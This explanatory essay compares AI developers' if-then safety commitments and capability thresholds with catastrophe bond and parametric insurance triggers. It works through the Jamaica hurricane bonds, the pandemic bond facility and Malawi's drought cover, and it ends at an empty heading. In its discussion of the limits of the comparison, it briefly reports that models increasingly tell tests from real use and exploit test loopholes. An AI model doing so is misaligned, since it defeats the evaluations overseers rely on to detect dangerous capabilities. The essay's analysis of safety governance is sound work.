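# Objective triggers for AI safety commitments: what catastrophe bonds and parametric insurance can teach

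## What is an objective trigger, and why would an AI safety commitment need one?

Several AI companies have promised to take stated precautions if their models become able to do certain dangerous things. Such a promise is an if-then commitment, and it is useful only if someone can tell when the "if" has come true. Insurers have worked on a similar drafting problem since the late 1990s, when they began selling contracts that pay out once a measured quantity, such as rainfall or air pressure, crosses a set threshold. Nobody has to add up the damage first. Both kinds of agreement depend on a trigger, which is a condition fixed in advance that sets off an agreed consequence when it is met.

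Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of if-then commitments, gave an example in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an international affairs think tank. It concerns an AI model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people have the expertise to make such a weapon, and very few of them would want to, but a model that could coach a novice would make that expertise available to anyone who could use the model. The developer therefore commits to two precautions if a model can give a malicious novice a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. It will release the model only in ways that reliably stop determined users from getting such advice, and it will store the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) where terrorists are very unlikely to get them. A developer that can't do both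 must not release the model, or even keep it.

It is hard to test whether a model has reached that point, even though Karnofsky is fairly specific about the condition. The novice has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and a "substantial" chance of success might mean more than 10 percent. Measuring that chance directly would mean recruiting people who fit the description, giving half of them the model and the other half only search engines and textbooks, telling everyone to build and release a weapon, and counting the successes. Nobody can run that experiment. Testers can replace the weapon with a harmless laboratory task of similar difficulty, but this is slow and expensive. They can also ask the model questions about chemistry and biology, which was the usual method in 2024. Answering questions is much easier than coaching someone through a weapons project, so a model that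 does badly is probably far from meeting the condition, but a good score doesn't show whether a model is dangerous.

Karnofsky's follow-up a few months later, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), predicted that easy tests would stop giving either reassurance or clear signs of danger as models improved. This had happened by 2025, when several companies released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices with biological weapons, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

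### Where the commitments came from

The idea took its current form in the autumn of 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), the first company document of the kind, took effect on September 19. A week later METR, a nonprofit then called ARC Evals that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published general guidance in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). METR said a good policy should state which observations would show that it is unsafe to continue, which protections the developer needs, how the developer will test for early warnings, what it will do if the protections are not ready (including whether it will pause), and how outsiders can check that it keeps its commitments. In October, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, urged companies to make "if-then" commitments as a stopgap until regulation arrived. They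 also called for government policies that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capability milestones and relax if progress slows.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu, agreed to publish safety frameworks, which are company policies on assessing and limiting severe risks from their models. According to the UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the frameworks had to include thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it. The companies promised that in the extreme case they would not develop or deploy a model at all. In the 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025.

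Most of these frameworks rest on capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which an if-then commitment applies. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’* (Pistillo, 2025) points out that companies use capability as a proxy for risk, because they presume that a model above a certain level is too dangerous without protective measures.

METR and Karnofsky both claim the same political advantage for these commitments. Someone who expects dangerous models next year and someone who never expects them can sign the same promise, because the first expects it to bring strong safeguards soon and the second expects it to require little beyond some testing. But the bargain lasts only if they later agree on whether the condition has been met. Otherwise, their argument about whether AI is dangerous will return as an argument about what a test result means, and at a bad time, when a company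 has a finished, expensive model it wants to sell.

The best short description of an objective trigger for AI is in the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a guide to company safety policies. It recommends "specific, testable observations", chosen so that observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met the threshold. A company with such a threshold can plan its response beforehand and act as soon as the threshold is met, and outsiders can hold the company to that response. Early frameworks mostly fell short of this standard. Pistillo collects complaints that their thresholds were too loosely worded to work as triggers. For example, reasonable observers could disagree about when a model gives "meaningfully improved assistance" to someone making a weapon.

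### Insurance that pays on a measurement

Ordinary insurance has an indemnity trigger, which depends on the insured party's losses. After a storm, a loss adjuster inspects the damage, the two sides may dispute the figure, and the money can take a long time to arrive. Parametric insurance uses a parametric trigger, which depends instead on a measured quantity such as earthquake magnitude, wind speed or flood depth. In *Uncertain waters*, a study for insurance supervisors, Garcia Ocampo and Lopez Moreira (2024) write that this quantity must correlate with the insured party's losses and be reported by an independent third party. The buyer gives up an exact match between payment and loss but gets the money fast and saves much of the expense of adjusting claims.

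A catastrophe bond can use either kind of trigger, and its payout comes from investors' money instead of an insurance company's reserves. In the usual arrangement, which the World Bank describes in *IBRD Funding Program*, the party that wants protection (the sponsor) signs an insurance contract with a special purpose vehicle, a legal entity that exists only for that transaction. The Financial Protection Forum's *Capital Market Instruments* (2025) calls the vehicle "bankruptcy-remote", meaning that the sponsor's insolvency should not make it insolvent too. The vehicle sells bonds to investors and puts the proceeds into highly rated securities, which a trust holds as collateral. While the bond runs, the sponsor pays premiums, and the vehicle passes these on to the investors together with the return on the collateral, as a regular interest payment called the coupon. If the specified disaster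 happens, the vehicle sells some or all of the collateral to pay the sponsor, and the investors lose that part of their principal. Otherwise, they get their principal back when the bond matures.

When the World Bank issues a catastrophe bond for a member country, it sells the bond itself, without the vehicle, and signs a matching contract with the country. In May 2026 it issued a $200 million hurricane bond for Jamaica, with a coupon equal to SOFR, a benchmark for short-term dollar interest rates, plus a funding margin of 0.12 percent and a risk margin of 6.75 percent a year (World Bank, 2026). Investors earn the risk margin, which comes to $13.5 million a year, for bearing the hurricane risk.

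In both arrangements, investors hand over the full amount before any hurricane forms, so nobody has to raise the money or be persuaded to pay after the trigger is met.

### The five parts of a trigger

Garcia Ocampo and Lopez Moreira divide a parametric product into the quantity, the threshold and the payout. For a comparison with AI, it helps to add the source of the measurement and the party that decides whether it has crossed the threshold, because the cases differ most on these two parts. In a catastrophe bond, the contract names a third party, called the calculation agent, to decide whether the trigger has been met.

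The table compares Jamaica's 2026 bond with Karnofsky's weapons example. The bond's details come from the World Bank's *Third Catastrophe Bond for Jamaica* (2026), except for the source of the data, which is from a trade directory entry, Artemis' *IBRD CAR Jamaica 2026* (2026). Central pressure is the air pressure in the middle of a storm, and is lower in stronger storms.

| Part | Jamaica's 2026 hurricane bond | Karnofsky's example commitment |
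|---|---|---|
| Quantity measured | Central pressure of a named storm, together with its track | A novice's chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction with the model as adviser |
| Source of the measurement | Storm-track files of the US National Hurricane Center | Tests by the developer or a government institute; no standard instrument |
| Line | A pressure threshold for each of 19 boxes on a map of the island and nearby waters | A "substantial" chance, perhaps more than 10 percent |
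| Who decides | Moody's RMS, a risk-modelling firm, as calculation agent | Left open; under a voluntary framework, normally the company |
| Consequence | Jamaica receives between 30 and 100 percent of $200 million | Strict limits on release and secure storage, or else no release and no storage |

The AI column is precise in places. "More than 10 percent" is as exact a threshold as any air pressure, and the consequence is reasonably clear. The problems are in the second and fourth rows, because there is no instrument for measuring whether a model has crossed the threshold, and nobody outside the company has the job of taking that measurement. More precise wording for the threshold would therefore help less than it seems to. If a company wrote "10.0 percent" into its framework, its critics would be no better able to tell whether a model had crossed it.

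### When the measurement and the harm come apart

Observers can all agree on whether a trigger has fired even if it measures the wrong thing. Basis risk is the risk that what a trigger measures does not match the harm it stands for. The result can be a missed trigger, which does not fire although the harm or danger is present, or a false trigger, which fires although the harm or danger is absent.

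Insurance has many examples of triggers that were not met despite serious losses. Jamaica got nothing from its earlier bond after Hurricane Beryl in 2024 because the air pressure narrowly missed the threshold, although the prime minister had declared the whole island a disaster area, according to Insurance Journal's *Jamaica Catastrophe Bond Headed for Full Payout After Hurricane, World Bank Says* (2025). Garcia Ocampo and Lopez Moreira describe two more cases. In the Indian state of Nagaland, a pilot policy against heavy rain did not pay out when floods came. Investigators found that the threshold was too high because the satellite data behind it differed widely from conditions on the ground. In Bali, a policy to protect the tourist trade from volcanic eruptions based its trigger on ashfall and distance from the volcano. During the 2018 eruption, visitors cancelled their trips and businesses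 closed, but the ash stayed below the threshold.

Better rainfall data might have made the Nagaland policy work. More accurate ash measurements would not have helped in Bali, because tourists avoid an erupting volcano however little ash lands on the hotel. Capability tests can likewise fail because they measure inaccurately or because they measure the wrong thing, and better instruments can fix only the first problem.

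For an AI commitment, a missed trigger occurs when a dangerous model looks harmless in testing. A model that fails a task may succeed with a differently worded request, a little more training or better tools. Testers therefore try to bring out the most a model can do, which is called elicitation. A false trigger occurs when a harmless model looks dangerous, perhaps because it has memorised the answers to similar tasks. METR warned in 2023 that nobody could be sure of building tests that catch early signs of danger without constant false alarms.

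One response is to set the threshold below the level of real concern. The UK government guide suggests deliberately low "buffer" thresholds, so that safeguards are in place before a model reaches that level. Bengio and colleagues argued in their 2023 paper for large safety margins because tests can sometimes demonstrate a dangerous ability but cannot reliably rule one out. With the same test, though, a lower threshold means fewer missed triggers and more false ones. Reducing both requires a test that tracks the danger better, which would also allow smaller margins. The right margin depends on the harm from each kind of error, since a false trigger delays a useful product and a missed one could lead to the attack that the commitment was meant to prevent.

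A more basic objection to objective triggers is that precision itself creates basis risk. *Emerging processes* concedes part of this, calling it unlikely that any set of predefined tests would catch every risk reliably enough and advising companies to weigh other evidence too, such as expert forecasts and odd results from exploratory work. An AI researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) made the objection more strongly about proposed "red lines" for AI that speeds up its own development: "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the abstract risk behind it. Another participant in the same study, who used to work at a leading AI company, called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A fixed line will sometimes lead to a bad decision that a thoughtful expert would avoid,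 but a company can't change the result by arguing. Whether that is a good trade depends on how far one trusts the expert and on who is paying them.

The comparison with hurricane bonds has limits. A bond pays after the event, but a commitment has to take effect before any harm, so by the time anyone discovers that an AI trigger missed a danger, it may be too late to learn from the mistake. A bond also has two parties with opposed interests and money at stake in the measurement, whereas an AI company often makes the promise, runs the tests and carries out the consequence alone. Storms also have a long record and do not react to being measured. Modellers used that record to estimate that Jamaica's 2026 bond will lose an average of 2.48 percent of its principal a year, but there is no comparable record of attacks carried out with advice from an AI. AI models can also react to being tested. Bengio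 and colleagues report in the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests.

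## How does a catastrophe bond decide whether to pay, and when does it get this wrong?

The sponsor of a catastrophe bond wants a trigger that closely tracks its losses. Investors want one that the sponsor can't influence, and both want to know soon after a disaster whether the bond will pay. No trigger meets all three goals well, so the market uses five main kinds.

An indemnity trigger follows the sponsor's losses exactly. According to *Designing Trigger Mechanisms for Epidemic and Pandemic Financing and Response* (Madhav, Oppenheim and Stefan, 2025), adding up those losses usually takes months and sometimes years, whereas a parametric trigger can release money within days or weeks. With an indemnity trigger, investors also have to trust the sponsor, which decides what to insure and settles the claims, and has less reason to be strict about claims when investors are paying.

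An industry loss index avoids most of that problem. A specialist firm estimates what the disaster cost all the insurers in a region, and the bond pays if the total passes a set amount. A single insurer can barely affect the total, but its own share of the damage may be unusually large or small. The estimate can also take months to settle.

With a modelled-loss trigger, the calculation agent feeds measurements of the real event, such as a hurricane's path and wind speeds, into a computer model the parties chose in advance. The model also contains a record of the sponsor's property, and the bond pays according to the loss the model calculates. Artemis reported that a World Bank bond for the Philippines worked this way and could pay 35, 70 or 100 percent of its principal, depending on the calculated loss.

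A parametric trigger uses the measurement directly, without a loss model. A parametric index combines several measurements into one number, giving more weight to those that matter most to the sponsor. Madhav and colleagues mention the Vita bonds, which protected an insurer against a surge in deaths. The bonds' formula weighted death rates in the general population to reflect the people the insurer covered.

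| Trigger | What must cross the threshold | Usual speed | Main source of error | Who could influence the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indemnity | The sponsor's own losses | Months to years | Disputed or late claims | The sponsor |
| Industry loss index | Estimated losses of all insurers | Weeks to months | The sponsor's share of the damage is unusual | Hardly any single company |
| Modelled loss | A loss calculated from measurements of the event | Weeks | Wrong assumptions in the model | The sponsor, through the property data it supplies |
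| Parametric index | A weighted combination of measurements | Days to weeks | Weights that no longer fit | Whoever takes the measurements |
| Parametric | A measurement | Days to weeks | Harm that the measurement does not reflect | Whoever takes the measurement |

Many sponsors use a parametric trigger because they can't use an indemnity trigger. Jean-Louis Monnier, who runs a catastrophe-bond business at the reinsurer Swiss Re, told Snape that indemnity triggers are "generally preferable" in *Jamaica's $150 million payout rekindles parametric concerns, but ILS market holds firm* (ILS, or insurance-linked securities, is the class of investment that includes catastrophe bonds). Insurers have detailed records of what they cover, but governments usually have none for uninsured homes and informal businesses, so they can't prove their losses in the way an indemnity trigger requires.

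An if-then commitment can't use an indemnity trigger either, because the precautions have to start before any loss occurs. Its trigger must instead be a measurement, an index of several measurements, or a model that estimates danger from measurements.

### Jamaica's bond as a worked example

The World Bank's 2026 hurricane bond for Jamaica has a fairly simple parametric trigger. Jamaica gets money if a storm's track enters one of 19 boxes in a grid around the island while the storm's central pressure is below the threshold for that box. Normal air pressure at sea level is about 1,013 millibars, and the thresholds in Jamaica's previous bond, from 2024, included 920, 940, 950 and 960. The designers can set a lower threshold, which requires a stronger storm, for boxes where a hurricane would do less damage.

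The payout rises linearly from the 30 percent minimum, or $60 million, to the full $200 million. Artemis reports that a storm with a pressure of 900 millibars or less can trigger the full payout by entering any box.

The World Bank publishes three risk figures for the bond. In a given year, the chance of any payout is 3.86 percent and the chance of a full payout is 1.08 percent. The expected loss, meaning the modelled average loss of principal per year, is 2.48 percent. These figures also imply the size of a typical partial payout. The chance of a partial payout is 3.86 − 1.08 = 2.78 percent, so:

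expected loss = (chance of full payout × 100%) + (chance of partial payout × average partial payout)

2.48% = 1.08% + (2.78% × average partial payout)

The average partial payout is therefore 1.40 ÷ 2.78, or about 50 percent of the principal. This is below 65 percent, the midpoint between 30 and 100 percent, so the modellers must expect partial payouts to fall mostly in the lower part of the range.

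The investors' risk margin of 6.75 percent is about 2.7 times the expected loss, so they earn $13.5 million a year for taking on an average annual loss of roughly $5 million. If the yearly odds stay constant, there is about an 85 percent chance that Jamaica will spend some $54 million over four hurricane seasons and receive no payout. The purchase can still make sense because a government needs money far more after a major hurricane than in an ordinary year. Investors could lose everything they put in, and they also bear the risk that the model is wrong.

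That last risk is hard to judge from outside. The 2024 bond had a similar grid, but its modelled chance of any payout was only 2.34 percent and its expected loss was 1.5 percent, according to Artemis' *IBRD CAR Jamaica 2024*. Between the two bonds, the World Bank replaced the modelling firm AIR Worldwide with Moody's RMS. The published figures alone don't show how much of the difference comes from an easier trigger and how much from a more pessimistic modeller.

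### Two hurricanes and one bond

Hurricane Beryl passed just off Jamaica's southern coast on July 3, 2024, about two months after the World Bank issued the 2024 bond. The storm's central pressure was 959 millibars near its closest point, then rose to 961 and 965 as it weakened. Artemis' *Jamaica battered by hurricane Beryl, but IBRD catastrophe bond appears safe* plotted the track against the grid and found that Beryl had entered two boxes, with thresholds of 950 and 940 millibars. Insurance Journal's *Catastrophe Bonds Dodge Losses After Beryl Hits Jamaica* (2024) reported that the fund manager Plenum Investments counted six boxes but also found the pressure too high for a payout in all of them.

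So the storm was at least nine millibars too weak for the boxes on Artemis' list. But the next closest box had a threshold of 960 millibars, which Beryl's 959 would have met. If Beryl had taken a slightly different track through that box at the same pressure, the bond would have owed Jamaica at least 30 percent of its principal, or $45 million.

Hurricane Melissa hit Jamaica directly on October 28, 2025. Its central pressure was 892 millibars as it reached the island, 67 lower than Beryl's, and still about 921 when it left the northern coast, according to Artemis' *Hurricane Melissa crosses Jamaica cat bond parametric boxes at 892mb*. The 892 reading alone was enough for a full payout. Melissa had also crossed several boxes at pressures low enough to trigger a payout for each, and the contract added these payouts together, so Jamaica would probably have received the full amount even if meteorologists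 had later revised the lowest reading upwards.

Artemis' *Jamaica cat bond marked near zero after Melissa landfall. Calculation process underway* reported that Jamaica's government had started the formal calculation. AIR Worldwide, the calculation agent, took the storm's pressure and path from the US National Hurricane Center, and on November 7 the World Bank (2025) announced that Jamaica would receive the full $150 million. Xuan You's *Beryl Missed, Melissa Paid* reports that the money arrived by December. Investors seem to have accepted the loss calmly. When the World Bank sold the larger replacement bond in May 2026, 25 investors took part, up from 15 in 2024.

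This speed was possible because Jamaica's bond uses the track file that the Hurricane Center releases soon after the storm. Artemis notes that some older bonds relied on a reanalysed version of the storm track, which could take weeks to appear and sometimes changed the numbers. The designers of Jamaica's bond gave up a possible gain in accuracy to get a result sooner and avoid later revisions.

### Was Beryl a missed trigger?

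Critics thought the bond had failed Jamaica. Ahmed and Rambarran (2024), in *World Bank Should Course-Correct for More Flexible Cat Bond Trigger Conditions*, objected that its conditions were "hard and specific", which protected investors and left the country exposed. They also criticised the small boxes, because a storm can do heavy damage across a wide area without meeting the threshold in any one box. Hurricanes Grace in 2021 and Ian in 2022 had caused considerable damage without triggering Jamaica's first bond, and the second bond was costing the country $10.5 million a year.

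George Richardson of the World Bank's treasury replied that "there is a trade-off", according to the Bretton Woods Project's *Jamaica's World Bank-brokered catastrophe bond fails to pay*. Investors charge more for a bond that pays out more often. If they went on demanding 2.7 times the expected loss, as in the 2026 figures, each extra $1 million of average yearly payout would cost Jamaica roughly $2.7 million a year in premiums. A government can cover storms that come every few years more cheaply with savings or a loan.

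The price of a looser trigger can vary, though. The 2024 bond paid investors a risk margin of 7 percent against an expected loss of 1.5 percent. The 2026 bond has a higher expected loss but a slightly lower margin. The change of modeller and stronger investor demand may explain some of the difference, but the two bonds suggest that Jamaica could get a looser trigger in a good market without paying much more.

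Conor Meenan of the Centre for Disaster Protection, which advises on disaster finance, argued that Jamaica's bond should not have paid out for Beryl. Artemis' *Jamaica's disaster insurance funds sufficient for Beryl despite no cat bond payout* explained that the bond had a 2.34 percent chance of paying out each year, so Jamaica had bought protection against losses expected about once in 42 years. Beryl was the fifth most damaging storm in the previous 25 years, so losses of that size had come about once every five years. Meenan admitted that 25 years is too short a record for a good estimate, and the comparison ignores changes in how much property was exposed. But five years is far enough from 42 that the conclusion holds even if the estimate is well off. Monnier likewise said that the bond was meant for an event like Melissa.

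The finance ministry had also said publicly that it did not expect every storm to trigger every kind of cover. Meenan conceded that others in the government disagreed.

Someone who expected help after any destructive hurricane would call Beryl a missed trigger, while someone who wanted cover only against the rarest disasters would say the bond worked as intended. The second view is stronger financially because it fits the odds that Jamaica paid for, but it may not convince an official who has just seen the prime minister declare the whole island a disaster area. An AI company could face the same argument after an attack that its model made somewhat easier, unless it had said beforehand how much help to an attacker its capability threshold was meant to detect.

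### A pandemic trigger with seven conditions

The World Bank created a much more complicated trigger for its Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility, a fund for fighting epidemics in the world's poorest countries. During the 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa, donors had been slow to send money while the cost of responding grew. *The devil's in the detail* (Tacheva, Brown and colleagues, 2025) quotes World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that an effective response would have cost $5 million in the first month, $71 million three months later and $490 million a month after that.

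In July 2017 the World Bank sold $320 million of pandemic bonds, along with $105 million of swaps, contracts that transfer the same risk without a bond. Donors paid the premiums. Class A, worth $275 million in bonds and swaps, covered influenza and coronaviruses. Class B, worth $150 million, covered Ebola, several other diseases, and coronaviruses at a lower severity than Class A. The modellers put the yearly chance of a payout at 4.92 percent for Class A and 9.44 percent for Class B, according to Artemis' *IBRD CAR 111-112*.

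The facility also had a separate "cash window", a smaller pot of donor money that a committee could spend at its discretion. The bonds and swaps formed the "insurance window", and they paid only if every condition held at once. For a coronavirus, the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists these:

- at least 250 cases in total;
- at least 250 deaths in countries eligible to borrow from the World Bank;
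- at least 12 weeks since the outbreak began;
- laboratory confirmation of more than 20 percent of cases;
- at least 20 deaths in each of two or more countries;
- exponential growth in the number of cases in the eligible countries, as calculated by AIR Worldwide from WHO data.

#### Ebola, 2018 to 2020

The first major test was an Ebola outbreak that began in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018. By December of that year, confirmed deaths had passed 250, enough for a 30 percent payout from Class B, or $45 million. But the contract also required at least 20 deaths in a second country, and the outbreak had not yet crossed a border. It reached Uganda in June 2019, by which time it had killed almost 1,400 people and the potential payout had risen to 60 percent. Four people died in Uganda, after a family crossed the border to seek treatment. The bonds never paid for this outbreak,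 although the death toll in the Congo had reached 1,700 by late July.

Madhav and colleagues argue that critics should have attacked the Bank's decision to design the facility for epidemics that spread across several countries, rather than the trigger. The distinction is useful, but it is a weak defense of the facility, because requiring spread across borders worked against the facility's purpose. Early spending can keep an outbreak inside one country, but this trigger blocked payment until the disease had killed 20 people in another.

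The reliance on official counts also made it hardest for the countries that most needed the money to prove they qualified for it. A death counts as confirmed only if a laboratory has tested for the disease, and the poorest countries have the fewest laboratories. Tacheva and colleagues note that Uganda may have missed some deaths.

#### COVID-19

The bonds paid out for COVID-19 after a long wait. Most of the dates below come from the World Bank's fact sheet and Artemis' record of the bond.

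| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2019 | China reports the outbreak to WHO, and the 12-week clock starts |
| January 30, 2020 | WHO declares an international emergency |
| March 2 | Some traders bid as little as 5 cents on the dollar for the Class B bonds |
| March 23 | The 12-week condition is met |
| April 9 | AIR Worldwide's first calculation finds too little growth, so nothing is due |
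| April 17 | The second calculation finds that growth met the condition on March 31 |
| April 27 | The facility allocates $195.84 million to 64 countries |
| September 30 | The last of the money has reached them |

By the beginning of March, investors were so sure of losing their money that the Class B bonds were almost worthless, but the contract didn't trigger a payout for another six and a half weeks. Its conditions were still not met on April 9. Artemis understood that this was partly because new cases were falling in China, which counted as an eligible country.

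The facility's defenders reasonably reply that most of the poorest countries received help before the worst of their epidemics, since together they had reported only 4,653 cases, 0.62 percent of the world total, when the trigger fired. The payout also exceeded the $107.2 million that donors had paid in premiums. But Meenan points out in *The future of pandemic financing* that those cases came from 59 countries, so the signs of a severe international crisis had been clear much earlier. And although the insurance window held $425 million, the contract capped the Class A payout at 16.67 percent, so the window could pay at most $195.84 million for any coronavirus.

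The Bank did not renew the insurance window when it expired in July 2020. Lawrence Summers, once the Bank's chief economist, called the facility "an embarrassing mistake".

#### What each added condition does

When a trigger requires several conditions together, each new one can only lower the chance of a payout or leave it unchanged. For three conditions, the rule is:

chance that all three hold = chance of enough deaths × chance of enough spread, given those deaths × chance of enough growth, given both

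Suppose half of the outbreaks with enough deaths also spread enough, and 70 percent of those are still growing when the agent checks. Then only 35 percent of the outbreaks with enough deaths will produce a payout. Several lenient conditions together can also prevent many payouts. Meenan counts seven conditions in the pandemic trigger. If an outbreak had a 90 percent chance of meeting each condition after meeting the earlier ones, it would meet all seven only 48 percent of the time.

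The trigger was hard to meet. *Consider inequality*, an article from the early months of the pandemic, reports that only two outbreaks since 2006 would have qualified for a payout. The Bank had bought cover that was expected to pay about this rarely, since the risk model's 9.44 percent yearly chance of a payout gives an average of 1.3 payouts over 14 years.

Adding conditions also delays payment, because a trigger that requires all of them can't fire until the last one is met. For COVID-19, the last was the growth condition. Calculating growth required two weeks of data on top of a 12-week wait, so no payout was possible in the first 14 weeks, however bad the outbreak was.

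The growth condition had another flaw. Unlike the death condition, which stays met once 250 people have died, it can lapse when growth stops. An outbreak that kills slowly may reach 250 deaths only after it has begun to fade, so the two conditions are never met at the same time. Meenan thinks COVID-19 itself might not have triggered the bonds if reported cases had followed a slightly different path.

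Nobody outside the negotiations knows exactly why the bond included the growth condition. Meenan suggests that it helped show whether an outbreak was getting worse and lowered the premium by making a payout less likely. He doubts that investors asked for it, because they had never seen such a condition and it made the bond harder to understand. Madhav and colleagues say that outsiders could not easily get the method and data needed to repeat the calculation. Even a precise measurement from an independent agent can therefore leave most people unable to tell whether the trigger is about to fire.

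The same arithmetic applies to AI safety commitments. If a company must find that several conditions all hold before its stricter safeguards apply, each added condition makes a missed trigger more likely and a false one less likely. That tradeoff may serve a company that wants to launch a product better than it serves the public.

### When the model behind the trigger is wrong

The pandemic facility's calculation agent applied the agreed rules correctly, but critics disliked the rules themselves. Malawi's insurer, by contrast, miscalculated the harm in the 2015–16 growing season.

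Malawi had bought drought cover from African Risk Capacity, an insurance pool for African governments. *Innovative health financing for refugees* explains that the pool uses weather data, crop data and information about vulnerable people to estimate the cost of a drought response, and pays when the estimate passes an agreed threshold. This is a kind of modelled-loss trigger. The rains failed badly, and the government declared a national disaster in April 2016. More than six million people needed food aid, but the pool's model estimated that only about 20,000 were affected, far too few for a payout.

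African Risk Capacity investigated and found that the model assumed farmers were growing a slow-ripening variety of maize, when many had switched to one with a shorter season. Varieties differ in when they need rain, so the model was checking for rain at the wrong times. The corrected model showed a severe drought, and in November 2016 the pool agreed to pay about $8 million. The money reached Malawi in early 2017, many months after the harvest had failed.

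As with the volcanic ash in Bali, more accurate measurements would not have helped. The error was also hard to foresee, because the assumption was probably reasonable when farmers grew the older maize. It became wrong as they changed what they planted, and nobody updated the model.

Malawi got its money only because its insurer, African Risk Capacity, was willing to reconsider whether to pay. The insurer belongs to its member governments and had good reason to keep their trust. Bond investors have no such reason, and under a strict contract they could have kept their principal even after everyone agreed the model was wrong.

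### Remedies, and the evidence for them

Insurers have several ways to reduce basis risk or limit the harm it does. They solve different problems, and there is little evidence for most of them.

#### Sliding payouts

With an all-or-nothing trigger, a difference of one millibar can decide whether a country receives the full payout or nothing. A sliding payout increases as the measurement goes further past the threshold, so a small measurement error usually causes only a small payment error. Jamaica's bond works this way above its 30 percent minimum, but the payout still jumps from nothing to that minimum, which is $60 million in the 2026 bond. The Philippine bond could pay 35, 70 or 100 percent, so it had three such jumps.

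A sliding scale of payouts doesn't help when the trigger measures the wrong thing, because the measurement may never reach the level at which payments begin. Jamaica's experience doesn't show whether a sliding scale works, because its bond paid nothing after Hurricane Beryl and the maximum after Hurricane Melissa.

#### Layers of cover with different triggers

Jamaica never relied on the bond alone. It has budget reserves for common, less costly disasters, then credit lines arranged in advance, then policies from CCRIF, a regional insurance pool for the Caribbean. The bond covers the rarest and worst storms.

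There is reasonable evidence that this worked. After Beryl, two CCRIF policies, one for tropical cyclones and one for heavy rain, were due to pay about $26.6 million, according to Ahmed and Rambarran. Jamaica could also have drawn $207 million from a credit line with the Inter-American Development Bank, though it apparently didn't. Meenan concluded that the total available exceeded the higher estimates of the damage. Insurance Business' *World Bank says Melissa may cause full payout of Jamaica Cat bond* reported that after Melissa, CCRIF paid $70.8 million for modelled losses from wind and storm surge and $21.1 million for rain. These payments were in addition to the $150 million from the bond.

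The layers helped because they had different thresholds and measured different things. A second bond that used central pressure and the same grid would not have paid out for Beryl either. But much of the money available after Beryl was credit, which Jamaica would have had to repay, so access to enough money did not mean the loss was insured.

#### Second triggers

A designer can also add a second trigger to the same contract, so that meeting either one is enough for a payout. Unlike the pandemic facility's joint conditions, each alternative trigger makes a missed payout less likely, but it also adds a risk of false payouts and raises the price.

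Ahmed and Rambarran want the second trigger to be a "soft" one that depends on judgement, such as a declaration of emergency. They point out that the World Bank already combines hard and soft triggers in a credit line for disasters. A declaration can take account of damage that no instrument measures. But Madhav and colleagues warn that officials may be more willing to declare an emergency if doing so releases money, especially to their own agency. They also warn that modellers find it hard to predict officials' decisions, so investors may charge extra for the uncertainty.

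A soft trigger therefore works better in a loan than in a bond. If a government declares an emergency too readily and draws on a credit line, it still has to repay the loan, whereas bond investors would lose their money.

#### Reserves for missed triggers

The pandemic facility's cash window was a reserve for outbreaks that didn't meet the conditions of the bonds. It paid $11.4 million for one Ebola outbreak in the Congo in 2018 and $50 million in 2019 for a larger one that didn't trigger the bonds. This is the clearest case of a remedy correcting a known failure. The $50 million was slightly more than the bonds would have paid at the first step, but less than they would have paid at 60 percent.

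Such a reserve brings back the discretion that the trigger was supposed to remove, because a committee decides whether to pay and the recipients can't plan on its decision. The reserve also helps only when the trigger wrongly fails to pay, not when it pays unnecessarily. Madhav and colleagues know of no epidemic fund with a mechanism for handling false triggers, though they suggest that a fund could move unneeded payouts into its cash reserve for later use.

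#### Scheduled resets

When a bond runs for several years, the chance that it pays can change even if its trigger stays the same. Suppose an insurer sponsors a bond that pays if a hurricane costs it more than $1 billion, and the model gives this a 2 percent chance each year. The insurer then takes on 20 percent more houses of the same kind in the same places, so every storm costs it 20 percent more. Weaker hurricanes would now trigger the bond, so investors would bear more risk than they agreed to.

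A reset rule in the original contract deals with this. Usually once a year, a modelling firm reruns the agreed model with current information about what the sponsor insures, and moves the threshold so that the chance of a payout returns to its original level. In the example, the threshold rises to $1.2 billion. Some contracts let the sponsor choose a somewhat higher or lower risk at the reset, and the investors' margin changes to match. For a parametric index, the firm can update the weights instead. Because the two sides settle the method before either knows whom the next change will favour, they have little to argue about later.

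Resets are routine in multi-year bonds with indemnity triggers, which shows that sponsors and investors accept them, but not that they reduce basis risk. A reset keeps the modelled chance of a payout constant, but the real chance can be very different if the model is wrong. In Malawi, running the same model every year with new rainfall data would have repeated the mistake about maize, because correcting it required checking what farmers were planting.

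#### Spreading the errors

Another way to manage basis risk is to hold many contracts. In a study described in Artemis' *Basis risk a manageable, programmable feature of parametric triggers*, Hang Gao and colleagues simulated portfolios of weather insurance. They found that the overall mismatch between payments and losses shrank towards zero as the number of independent contracts grew, because unjustified payouts on some contracts offset uncompensated losses on others. The distance between the insured place and the weather station also strongly affected the mismatch.

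This helps an insurer or a large fund, but not a farmer or a country with a single policy, who loses just as much from a missed payout even if someone else was paid by mistake. AI safety commitments are closer to the single policy, because one company delaying a harmless model for three months doesn't make up for another releasing a dangerous one.

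## What triggers have AI companies written into their safety frameworks?

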